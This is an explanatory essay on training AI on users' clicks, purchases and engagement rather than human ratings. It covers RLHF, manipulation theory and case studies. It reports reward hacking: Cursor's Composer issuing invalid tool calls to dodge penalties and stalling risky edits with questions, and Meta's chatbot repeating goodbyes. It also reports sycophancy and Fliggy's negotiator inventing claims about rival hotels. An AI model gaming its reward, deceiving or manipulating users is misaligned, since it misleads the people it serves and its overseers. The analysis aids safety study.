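# Training AI on changes in human behavior instead of human judgments of outputs

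## What counts as training on behavior and what counts as training on approval

Developers shape an AI model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. Training on approval bases the reward on a person's judgment of the output, while training on behavior bases it on what people do after seeing the output, such as whether they click, buy, keep talking, donate or come back. Online advertising and recommender systems have long relied on behavioral signals, and companies now use them to train language models too.

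Suppose a customer asks a streaming service's AI assistant how to cancel her subscription. The assistant replies that she can do it under "Billing", that her plan will run to the end of the month, and that a cheaper plan exists if price is the problem. The company can score this reply by having a reader rate the exchange for clarity and honesty, or by checking a month later whether the customer is still paying. The reader's rating doesn't depend on what the customer does next. The second score depends only on that, so if the assistant had sent her to a page with no cancel button and she had given up, the company would have logged a success.

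### Reinforcement learning, reward models and RLHF

Either score can be used as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, the output is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody has to specify what a good reply looks like. When a task takes many steps, as a long conversation does, the procedure adds up the rewards and usually shrinks later ones by a fixed factor per step. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten turns away counts for about 35% of its original value. A factor of 1 leaves later rewards at full value, so training can reinforce influence that takes a long time to produce a reward.

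Training consumes far more scores than people can supply by hand, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sets out the standard recipe. People look at pairs of outputs and pick the better one. The reward model gives each output a score r, and developers fit those scores so that they best explain the choices people made, on the assumption that

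P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two outputs with equal scores should each win half the time. An output that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win about 88%. Developers then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

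That one score has to cover everything a reader cares about. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the qualities it compresses, along with the annotator's own culture and psychology. A model trained hard on such a rough score may learn reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training a chatbot at Meta partly on a prediction of which replies would receive a heart emoji. When they pushed this objective too far, the model began ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which is presumably why goodbyes scored well.

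A reward model can be fitted to comparisons that aren't opinions. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, took pairs of ads that differed only in their text, marked the one with the higher click rate as "preferred", and fitted a reward model in the usual way. They describe the method as an extension of RLHF in which thousands of Facebook users "rate" each ad by clicking or not clicking. This is fair as mathematics but a stretch as a description of what the users are doing, since someone who scrolls past an ad hasn't compared it with anything and isn't trying to grade it. Whether a model is being trained on behavior or on approval therefore depends on where the labels come from, not on the name of the algorithm.

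### From judgment to behavior

The common signals run roughly from considered judgment to plain conduct.

| Signal | Who gives it | What they have seen | When they give it | Do they know it is feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert comparison | A paid annotator with written instructions | Two or more replies to the same request | While reading, as a work task | Yes |
| Thumbs-up | A user who chooses to press it | One reply to their own request | Usually just after reading | Yes, though perhaps not that it may train a model |
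| Emoji reaction | A user who chooses to react | One reply, in the flow of a chat | Just after reading, often at a goodbye | Partly; it can also be a social gesture |
| Continuing the conversation | Any user who types again | The conversation so far | Seconds or minutes later | Usually not |
| Returning next week | Any user who comes back | Earlier conversations, and how the advice turned out | Days later | Usually not |
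| Click | Anyone who sees the link or ad | The text, but not what lies behind it | Within seconds | Usually not |
| Purchase | A buyer | The pitch and the offer, often not the product in use | Minutes to days later | Usually not; the aim is to buy |
| Measured change of belief | A study participant | A whole conversation | Before and after it | They know they are reporting an opinion; they are not rating the replies |

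Annotators get the most guidance. Lambert points to the labeling instructions OpenAI published for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, which include pages on how to rank answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. Ordinary users sometimes compare answers too, when ChatGPT shows them two side by side, but more often they see one reply and rate it thumbs up or thumbs down. This user feedback is also a form of approval, but with no second answer to compare, each person has to judge the reply by their own standard of a good answer.

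Emoji reactions are a borderline case between approval and behavior. Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on a message and pick a heart, and Han and colleagues report that about one message in a thousand receives one. A heart expresses liking, but they chose it as a reward partly because it correlated with users coming back. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Han and colleagues also name continuing the conversation and returning the next day as signals that a developer could train on directly.

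The survey of RLHF makes a related distinction between explicit feedback, which people give to communicate a preference, and implicit feedback, which they leave as a side effect of doing something else. Implicit feedback is plentiful and can carry information that no rating has. For example, a user who returns after a week has had time to find out whether the advice worked, which an annotator never learns. Another problem with ratings, Han and colleagues argue, is that annotators following a rulebook may not share the priorities of the people who use the product.

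Behavior is hard to interpret. A user may keep typing because the answer was fascinating or because it was wrong. A subscriber may stay because she likes the service or because she could not work out how to cancel. Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different things, but a reward based on behavior has to treat them as the same. The behavior a developer can measure is often even further from preference. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to train on purchases, but these were too rare to give a steady signal, so they used clicks. People click before they have seen what is on offer, so clicks mostly measure how attractive it sounded.

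Measured change of belief is an unusual case because the person does state an opinion, though not about the model's replies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked consenting British adults how far they agreed with a political statement, had them talk with a model that was trying to persuade them, and asked again. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 such conversations to predict the change in belief, then used it to pick the most persuasive of a dozen or more candidate replies at each turn. A reply scored well if it changed participants' beliefs, whether or not they thought it was a good reply, so the method belongs with those that use clicks and purchases.

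### Persuasion and manipulation

Rewarding a model for persuading people does not necessarily reward it for wronging them, because persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what someone believes or does by fair or unfair means. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the word this way. It distinguishes rational persuasion as a kind of persuasion that is open about its goal and offers facts and reasons the person can weigh. Manipulation influences people by bypassing their reasoning. It is typically hidden and often against the person's interests, though philosophers dispute how much either feature should count.

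The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which define it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery that induces faulty beliefs and emotions, or as pressure that falls short of force. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential version of the first. It defines manipulation as hidden influence that deliberately exploits weaknesses in how people decide, where "hidden" means that the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it. On this account, deception is a special case of manipulation, because planting a false belief is one way to influence someone without their knowledge.

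The standard objection is that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are done openly, yet most people would call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues answer that such tactics are usually failed attempts at concealment. This seems strained for a teenager who nags for a phone and hides nothing. They also hold that manipulation harms people by threatening their autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy must be shown separately.

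Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, wanted a notion that would fit machines whose designers never meant them to manipulate anyone. They describe it by four factors, and find a difficulty with each:

- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It may never discover how, however, and a model without any such incentive can still copy manipulative passages from the text it learned from.
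- **Intent.** A system has intent, in their sense, if one can understand it as planning how its behavior will affect some objective. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is unclear what they must be unaware of: that a system is operating at all, how its makers trained it, or how it picks its words.
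- **Harm.** The natural test is whether the person would have been better off without the influence. But people change anyway, and someone has to decide which changes are bad. A mathematics tutor that puts exercises in the most effective order changes its students on purpose, and would be useless otherwise.

An app that reminds a patient each evening to take her tablet changes her behavior, and if its developer trained it on doses taken, it has an incentive to do so. But she asked for the reminder, she can see its purpose, and it brings up a reason she already has. Susser and colleagues do not count purely informational prompts, such as nutrition labels, as manipulation, and the reminder belongs with them. Further training on the same reward could lead the app to favor messages like "your children are counting on you". The patient can see that this is a guilt trip, so it is hard to classify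 as manipulation under the hidden-influence account, and she may be healthier for it. Only an account that includes pressure or faulty emotion clearly counts such messages as manipulation.

A countdown timer on a sales page is harder to classify. If the timer restarts whenever the page reloads, the deadline is false. If the deadline is real, the timer gives true and useful information, but large red digits may also draw more attention to the deadline than to the question of whether to buy. Under one of the trickery accounts in the encyclopedia, drawing excessive attention to something less relevant already counts as leading a person astray. The shopper sees the clock but may not notice that it is hurrying her, so whether the influence is covert depends on whether she has to notice only the clock or also its effect on her. A definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also requires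 the system's objective to be hidden. Most timers would not meet that definition, since everyone knows that a shop wants to sell.

A false "last one in stock" notice is the clearest of the three cases. It creates a false belief to get a shopper to buy, so it is manipulation on both the trickery account and the hidden-influence account, at least if someone chose the lie. The shopper may still end up with something she wanted at a fair price. Akbulut and colleagues handle this by separating harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation always involves the first because it subverts the person's reasoning, while the second may or may not follow.

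Training complicates the question of intent. Suppose that no one at the shop wrote the false stock notice, and that a model tried many phrasings and training kept the one that sold most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses almost this case, in which an algorithm tests variations of an interface and keeps whatever raises a target behavior. One could say that this isn't manipulation because no one intended it, or that manipulation doesn't require intent. One could also blame carelessness, either because the system operates with no regard for whether it gives people good reasons, or because its designer took too little care to prevent this. The carelessness view is the most useful for judging a training method, because an outsider can check what the developer rewarded and what precautions it took, and because the shopper is misled in the same way whoever chose the words.

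Sycophancy, which overlaps with manipulation but is a separate fault, means telling people what they want to hear even when it is untrue or against their interests. If the streaming customer complains about a correct charge and the assistant agrees that it looks like a mistake, she may well press the thumbs-up. The reply is sycophantic because it pleases her by saying something false. If the designers wanted the thumb to reward accurate help, it is also reward hacking. Whether it is manipulation too depends on which of the accounts above is used. Carroll and colleagues describe a version that plainly would be, in which a system manipulates its users into giving feedback that raises its reward without benefiting them.

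## How clicks, purchases and continued use become a reward

A company that wants to train on behavior already has most of the data it needs, because its servers log what users do. It is harder to decide which actions count as a success and which of the model's words get credit for them. Companies have published accounts of doing this for ads, chatbots, coding tools and sales agents. They usually describe the gain in the target metric precisely but give much less detail about what else changed.

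### Clicks on ads

Meta's software for advertisers includes a tool that rewrites ad text. An advertiser types some text, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop, a language model suggests other versions, and the advertiser picks up to five to run. Meta launched the tool in November 2023 with a model trained to imitate curated examples. Jiang and colleagues then trained a successor, AdLlama, on clicks.

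The researchers' data came from an older feature that lets advertisers submit several hand-written texts for one ad, with the same image, title and target audience. They drew about 7 million of the pairs described earlier from texts with at least 2,000 views each. They attribute the difference in clicks within a pair to the text, since only the text differed. That seems mostly right, but the feature also shows versions that do well more often, and if two versions reached somewhat different people, part of the difference in clicks is due to the audience.

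They also tried predicting each text's click rate directly, but that model was worse at predicting which of two similar texts would do better, and training depends on getting that order right. So they used the Bradley–Terry model, the RLHF formula given earlier, which converts the difference between two texts' scores into the probability that the first will get more clicks.

The reward model's training penalty for each pair was −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the recorded winner. The penalty is 0.31 if the winner's score is one point higher than the loser's (P = 0.73) and 1.31 if it is one point lower (P = 0.27).

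On pairs it had not seen, the reward model picked the text with the higher observed click rate about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of its errors come from noise in the labels. Suppose one text has a true click rate of 3% and the other 3.3%. After 2,000 views each, they will have about 60 and 66 clicks, but chance moves each count by about eight, so the better text will get fewer clicks roughly three times in ten. Jiang and colleagues argue that a click rate is still a less noisy label than the opinions of a few annotators, because it pools the behavior of thousands of people. A small edge over chance can also be enough for training, which averages over a very large number of texts.

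Next, they trained the ad-writing model against these scores with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a model in small steps. For each original ad x, the model writes a new version y, and PPO tries to raise the average value of

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

This is the text's predicted appeal minus penalties for drifting away from a reference model and for length. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures drift by comparing how probable the same text is under the new model and the reference model, and is zero when the two agree. The constants β and α set the size of the penalties. Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the model otherwise tended to write overly long ads. No term in the formula depends on whether the ad is true, although the drift penalty helps indirectly by keeping the model's writing close to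 the reference model's.

These penalties did not fully prevent reward hacking. PPO reliably raised the score, but after a certain number of steps the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers therefore used a second reward model, fitted to different data, and a small round of human comparisons to choose which version of the model to keep. Human judgments of the text thus helped decide when to stop training, even though the reward came entirely from behavior.

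From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to AdLlama or to an improved version of the imitation model. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3% of views. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%, so the test is better evidence of a gain than of its size. Advertisers with AdLlama created the same number of ads but 18.5% more variations of them. Some of the extra clicks may have come from Meta's delivery system having more versions to choose from.

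Jiang and colleagues took the additional variations as a sign that advertisers were more satisfied. They report only views and clicks for the people who saw the ads. Clicks were a stand-in for purchases, but the researchers do not report whether purchases rose, whether the ads were accurate or whether buyers were later satisfied. Their discussion of limitations covers creativity, tone and the variety of ads on the platform, but not truthfulness.

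What could go wrong was limited because an advertiser had to select each text before it ran, and because the model was trained in a single round on old ads by human writers. Jiang and colleagues suggest training the model on the results of its own ads, which could let it discover approaches that no copywriter had tried. That would make the system better at its task, but it would also make the missing measurements more important.

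### From clicks to purchases

Click data can be noisy enough to spoil the training. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write product titles for a large Alibaba shopping platform. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on preferred and rejected texts, without a separate reward model. A model trained on products with at most 100 views ranked test pairs correctly 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for one trained on products with more than 500 views. An early version trained on 50,000 pairs wrote titles that beat the human-written ones in only 42.1% of live comparisons.

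To filter out the noise, Chen and colleagues ran each live test twice in parallel under identical settings. A comparison got full weight if the same title won both times and half weight otherwise, and larger wins counted for more. They also gave the model a wider range of good titles to imitate. Compared with human-written titles, the finished system raised clicks by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02%, though revenue was used only in the evaluation.

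*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Baidu, the Chinese search company, that writes ads to appear beside search results. Part of its reward is the predicted share of ad views that lead to a click and then a conversion, such as a purchase or sign-up. A second model predicts this from the search query, the ad's details and its text, so training does not have to wait for customers to respond. The rest of the reward covers length and format, variety, relevance, correctness and compliance with advertising rules.

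In live use, actual conversions per view rose by 9.19% over Baidu's older ad writer. A model trained only to imitate good ads had already achieved a 5.25% increase, so reinforcement learning added about 4%.

Wang and colleagues also added the parts of the reward one at a time, which shows fairly directly what the conversion signal does alone. These are the values after 150 steps of training:

| Parts of the reward | Predicted conversions per view | Semantic quality | Variety |
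|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 | 0.478 |
| The same plus conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 | 0.211 |
| The same plus variety | 0.320% | 0.621 | 0.894 |
| The same plus semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 | 0.923 |
| Full system, with penalties tied to individual words | 0.203% | 0.939 | 0.965 |

"Semantic quality" here combines correctness, relevance and compliance. Rewarding conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate but cut the quality score by a quarter. When the reward also covered quality and variety, more than three-quarters of the predicted improvement disappeared. Some of the lost improvement may have come from ads that sold by overclaiming, and some may have existed only in the predictions, if the model had found wording that the predictor overrated. Wang and colleagues did not test the intermediate versions on customers, so the contribution of each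 is unknown.

The full system passed Baidu's compliance screening 93.98% of the time, compared with 73% for the older ad writer. Annotators also preferred its ads to the imitation model's more often than the reverse. Wang and colleagues do not report what customers thought after buying.

### Keeping people talking

Companies were rewarding chatbots for engagement well before the current generation of models. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how this was done on Chai, an app whose bots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers labeled a reply as good if the user sent another message and bad if the conversation ended there. Later they required at least two more messages for a reply to count as good. Because no annotator had to read the replies, they could collect tens of millions of examples.

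The chatbot was GPT-J, a small model by today's standards, fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it dull. For each turn, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. Irvine and colleagues did not use the reward to change the chatbot's weights. Hackenburg and colleagues used the same kind of selection for belief change. This selection is weaker than reinforcement learning because it can only choose among replies the model would have drafted anyway, but it also shifts the replies users see toward higher reward.

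Irvine and colleagues report conversations up to 70% longer and a rise of more than 30% in retention, the share of users who were still active after thirty days. The two figures do not come from the same run. In the thirty-day test they compared three reward models with no reward model at all:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
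| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Rewarding replies that users didn't ask to replace brought back about twice as many additional users as rewarding longer chats. A user who asks for a different reply is rejecting one particular output, so this signal is close to approval. If Chai had judged its rewards by conversation length, it would have picked the least effective one for its commercial goal.

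The length of a conversation also depends on things unrelated to the quality of the replies. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. A longer conversation is also not necessarily good for the user. Irvine and colleagues assume that people stay because they are enjoying themselves, and treat engagement as the property to optimize. They collected star ratings of individual replies, but did not measure users' well-being or ask whether users were glad to have spent the time.

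### Hearts and goodbyes

For Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues trained the reward model to predict heart reactions, using a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart. They then trained the chatbot on a weighted mix of three scores. Helpfulness, based on annotators' comparisons, had a weight of 0.7, and safety had 0.3. The heart score had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive version.

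Meta compared the versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and by 28% with the aggressive one. The larger gain was an increase from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to about 128. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16%, respectively, and safety scores fell in both versions. The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

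The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% and 2.8% in the two versions trained on hearts. In the training data, messages with that word had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

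This result is odd because Meta chose the signal for its correlation with retention. But that correlation doesn't show that getting more hearts from users, by whatever means, will bring them back. Han and colleagues report how the training affected hearts, but not how it affected retention. Chai's reward would have discouraged goodbyes, since one that ended the conversation would have counted as a failure. Two companies with similar products could end up with chatbots that prolong conversations or cut them short, depending on which event they chose to count.

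The heart score also had faults that were harder to see. It was poor at separating factual from non-factual replies. It was also low for justified refusals, because users seldom send a heart after a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering these cases out of the data helped only a little, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to compensate.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly on hearts, the average heart score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts among real users. Han and colleagues recommend the score as a check before release, alongside tests of helpfulness, factuality and safety, and warn that on its own it would mostly reward a positive tone. The score's accurate forecasts are compatible with the goodbyes, because a predictor can be accurate for models that weren't trained to raise its score and much less accurate for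 one that was.

### Code that programmers keep

User behavior is a better training signal for coding tools than for most other tools, because programmers can read a suggestion before accepting it and often find out quickly whether it works. Tab, a feature of the AI code editor Cursor, predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they trained Tab on which suggestions users accept and reject.

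Their simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model does best by offering nothing when p is lower. If the reward had counted acceptances and ignored rejections, the model would have done best by making suggestions constantly. The actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

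Strictly speaking, each training update needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions to its users. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had far fewer bad ones to dismiss. The behavior-based reward made the product less intrusive, largely because its designers had penalized bothering users.

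Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' responses, updates the model, tests it and releases it. In A/B tests, Composer's code edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the codebase, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Whether an edit remains is more informative than whether someone accepted it, because by then the programmer has had time to run the code.

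Composer also learned two ways to increase its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it issues to do things like read a file. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to issue an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid being penalized. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad outcomes.

In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so the model could not be penalized for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the reward gave it no reason to stop. The habit was harder to recognize as a fault because such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous. The rate of editing fell sharply before Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

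Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live users makes reward hacking more likely but easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will object, so each hack in effect becomes a bug report. This is plausible for faults users can see. But Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so code that runs today but will be very hard to maintain next year would still earn a good reward. The reward would also miss any effect on the programmer that takes longer than an hour to appear.

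### Sales agents

Sales are the natural reward for a company that sells things, but the systems companies have described so far use sales less directly than one might expect.

Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform, uses a language model to call hotel managers and persuade them to lower their prices. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, trained the model with rewards from three sources. The main source was a reward model based on 6,632 examples, in many of which language experts and experienced negotiators compared replies. Another language model judged the conversation against a list of faults, and simple rules caught problems such as garbled formatting. Points from the judge and the rules could at most double the main score or cancel it.

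The hotel's agreement was used only to evaluate the agent, not to reward it. A live test on 9,653 conversations compared the agent with the platform's older dialogue system. Hotels agreed to 25.26% of the agent's price requests, up from 19.32% with the older system. Zeng and colleagues describe the agent's rate as comparable to that of human negotiators. More hotels also responded after the agent's opening line, 58.86% compared with 46.72%. The test did not measure whether managers were satisfied with the call or the price.

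By the definitions used here, this is approval-based training, but the approval comes from the side that wants the concession. The judge deducted points if the agent failed to press a calm manager for a lower price. It also deducted points for ignoring a manager's agitation, and more points for treating silence as consent. These are sensible rules for a negotiator, but none of them gives independent weight to the hotel's interests.

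Zeng and colleagues give examples of replies they present as better than the human-written reference. In one, the agent tells an e-sports hotel that several nearby rivals have already cut their prices. According to the published instructions, the agent has only the target price and the current price. Unless the live system had access to more information, the agent made up the claim about rivals, and neither the experts' preferences nor the rules against fabrication prevented it.

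Javo, a shopping assistant for retail, travel and service websites, was trained using steps toward a sale. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the largest field test of such an agent so far. Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo, and he does not claim that the study had independent statistical review, registration or outside ethics approval.

Javo first learned by imitating sellers in 4.6 million commercial conversations. Its developers then assembled 190,000 pairs of seller messages from similar points in different conversations. The preferred message was followed by the customer stating an intention to buy, making a booking or giving contact details, and the rejected one by the customer stalling or leaving. Training therefore used signs that a sale was near, while completed purchases and revenue were mostly used for evaluation. The preference labels can credit a message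 for eagerness the customer already had. Pairing messages from similar points reduces this problem but can't remove it.

The developers added 34,000 examples of restraint, such as not inventing discounts, not making claims that weren't in the catalog and handing over to a human when asked. A version without these examples sold slightly better on a benchmark with simulated customers, scoring 7.13 out of 10 compared with 7.01 for the full version. But it was less reliable on a test of handling retail requests within store policy. It succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 73% for the full version and 65% for the model before any sales training.

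The field test ran from May to September 2026 on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with having no agent (95% interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Among visitors who started a chat, it converted 21.6% more than an assistant built on GPT-5.2 with the same tools and safeguards. On the 20 sites with human chat staff, 11.26% of Javo's conversations led to a sale, booking or lead, compared with 11.20% of the staff's.

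Tannenbaum measured customers' experience more thoroughly than the other developers. In a survey after the chat, customers rated their satisfaction 4.42 out of 5 with Javo and 4.43 with human staff. Returns, cancellations and complaints were slightly lower with Javo than with no agent. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and pressure tactics, such as false scarcity, in 0.01%.

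These are good results, but they depended partly on safeguards. The website's software checked prices, discounts and policy statements before customers saw them, and both AI assistants had instructions not to use false urgency or invented reviews. The test therefore provides little evidence about what training on sales signals would have produced without those safeguards. The survey covered only customers who answered it, and it measured how they felt just after chatting. Five months was also too short to show whether customers came back.

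A model can be trained on the value of sales without being able to influence customers. In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) built a model that listens to a salesperson's call and decides only when to give up. They worked out from past calls when it would have been best to stop, weighing the profit from a sale against the cost of the salesperson's time, and trained the model to imitate those decisions. On recorded calls from a European telecommunications firm, it would have kept 130 of 132 sales while cutting total call time by 36%. Manzoor and colleagues estimate that using the saved time for new calls would raise sales by 33%. Because the model never speaks to customers, it can raise its reward only by predicting them better.

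### The systems compared

Gains in the table are relative changes unless marked as percentage points. "None reported" means the developers published no measured harm, but they may not have looked for any.

| System | Signal used in training or selection | Delay before the signal | Method | Measured gain | Measured side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdLlama | Which of two ad texts had the higher click rate | Seconds per click, then pooled over thousands of views | Reward model, PPO | Clicks +6.7% | Irrelevant or repetitive text when training ran too long |
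| Alibaba product titles | Clicks compared with a human-written title | Up to two weeks of testing | Direct preference optimization | Clicks +1.11%, revenue per thousand views +1.02% | None reported |
| RELATE | Predicted conversions, plus quality and variety | None in training; a model predicts the outcome | Reinforcement learning | Conversions per view +9.19% | Semantic quality 0.881 to 0.658 when conversions were rewarded without it |
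| Chai | User keeps talking and does not ask for another reply | Seconds to minutes | Best of four drafts | Retention +30.3% | None reported |
| Meta's chatbot | Heart reactions, plus helpfulness and safety | Just after reading | Reward models, repeated training on the best of four drafts | Hearts +28% | Helpfulness −16%, lower safety, more goodbyes |
| Cursor Tab | Suggestion accepted or rejected | Usually seconds | Reinforcement learning on live data | Acceptance rate +28%, with 21% fewer suggestions | None reported |
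| Cursor Composer | Users' responses to its edits | Within an hour | Reinforcement learning on live data | Lasting edits +2.28% | Broken tool calls, avoidance of risky edits |
| Fliggy negotiator | Expert preferences, AI judge and rules; no sale | None; the scores come from transcripts | Reinforcement learning | Agreements +5.94 points | None reported; hotel satisfaction not among the live metrics |
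| Javo | Stated intent to buy, booking or lead | Later in the same conversation | Imitation, then preference optimization | Revenue per visitor +10.0% | Policy test 73% to 58% without restraint examples; satisfaction level with human staff |

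## Why a behavioral reward gives a model reason to change people

A company that trains on purchases can fairly say that it rewards sales, not influence over customers. For a fixed audience, however, the two rewards favor the same outputs. Let Y(a) be what a person does after seeing output a, scored 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise, and let Y(none) be what the same person would have done without any output. Training on purchases favors the output with the highest average outcome, E[Y(a)]. Training on influence would favor the output with the highest

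E[Y(a)] − E[Y(none)]

The term after the minus sign does not depend on a. It lowers every output's score by the same amount, so the same output still has the highest score.

Suppose that out of 1,000 visitors to a shop's website, 30 would buy with no message, 35 after a plain description and 42 after a description with a countdown timer. If the model is rewarded for every purchase, the timer version scores 42 and the plain one 35. If it is rewarded only for purchases beyond the 30 that would have happened anyway, they score 12 and 5. The timer version scores 7 higher either way, because those 30 purchases count equally for both messages. The model can raise its score only by finding messages that change what visitors do.

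This also holds when the model tailors its message to each visitor, because the message can't change that visitor's baseline. In the political persuasion study described earlier, a reward for participants' final level of agreement would have favored the same replies as the reward for their change of belief, because no reply could change their initial opinions.

The plain description led five visitors to buy, presumably by telling them something useful, but a reward based on purchases would be the same if they had bought under pressure.

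### Choosing whom to address

The equivalence fails when the model also chooses whom to address and is rewarded only for what those people do. For example, say it can send one message, to either Ann or Ben. Ann has a 90% chance of buying without the message and 91% with it, while Ben's chance would rise from 10% to 30%. Rewarding any purchase by the recipient favors writing to Ann, by 0.91 to 0.30, whereas rewarding only the purchases the message adds favors writing to Ben, by 0.20 to 0.01. Writing to Ben is better for the company, which can then expect 1.20 purchases from the two of them instead of 1.01.

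*Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits for Causal Marketing* (Sawant, Namballa and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built for Amazon's fashion campaigns to deal with this problem. The paper points out that a model trained on raw purchases may keep advertising apps to someone who buys plenty of apps anyway. It cites an estimate that Amazon's recommender caused only about a quarter of the clicks usually credited to it. It also notes that comparing every campaign with one common baseline leaves the ranking of campaigns unchanged, which is the same as the fixed-audience result.

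Marketers call the prediction of extra purchases uplift modeling. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) divides customers into the usual four groups: "sure things", who buy regardless, "lost causes", who never buy, "do-not-disturbs", who buy unless a company contacts them, and "persuadables", who buy only if a company contacts them. The same reasoning applies to keeping customers. Ascarza argued that companies should direct retention offers at the customers most likely to respond, not at those most likely to leave (American Marketing Association, 2019).

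This correction saves money, but it also strengthens the incentive to influence people. A model that gets credit for every purchase by a recipient can do well by finding willing buyers, without changing their behavior, whereas a model trained on uplift has to find people whose behavior it can change. Measured uplift may be identical for customers who simply hadn't heard about the sale and customers who give in to pressure.

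### Choices, beliefs and preferences

A model may influence someone more or less deeply, by changing a choice as they make it, a belief that will affect later choices, or a lasting preference.

If the assistant sends the customer who wants to cancel her streaming subscription to a page with no cancel button, it changes her choice tonight, but she still wants to leave and may be angrier when she tries again tomorrow. If it tells her falsely that every rival has raised its prices, it changes a belief, and she may stay until she checks. If the service spends months building up her taste for series that end each episode on a cliffhanger, she may no longer want to cancel. That would be a preference shift, and learning the facts about rival services wouldn't reverse it. Each kind of influence can also be benign, as when the assistant reminds her of a film she meant to watch, corrects a mistake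 about the price, or introduces her to documentaries she comes to love.

These forms of influence benefit the company at different times. The missing button helps immediately. The false claim helps whenever she thinks about leaving, for as long as she believes it. Changing her taste helps later, and may first require weeks of recommendations that she finds less appealing. If the reward depends only on whether she is still a subscriber tomorrow, training does little to favor the slow change of taste over the missing button. If the reward is the total of her payments over a year, the change of taste may be worth the most, and the missing button may lose money by driving her away.

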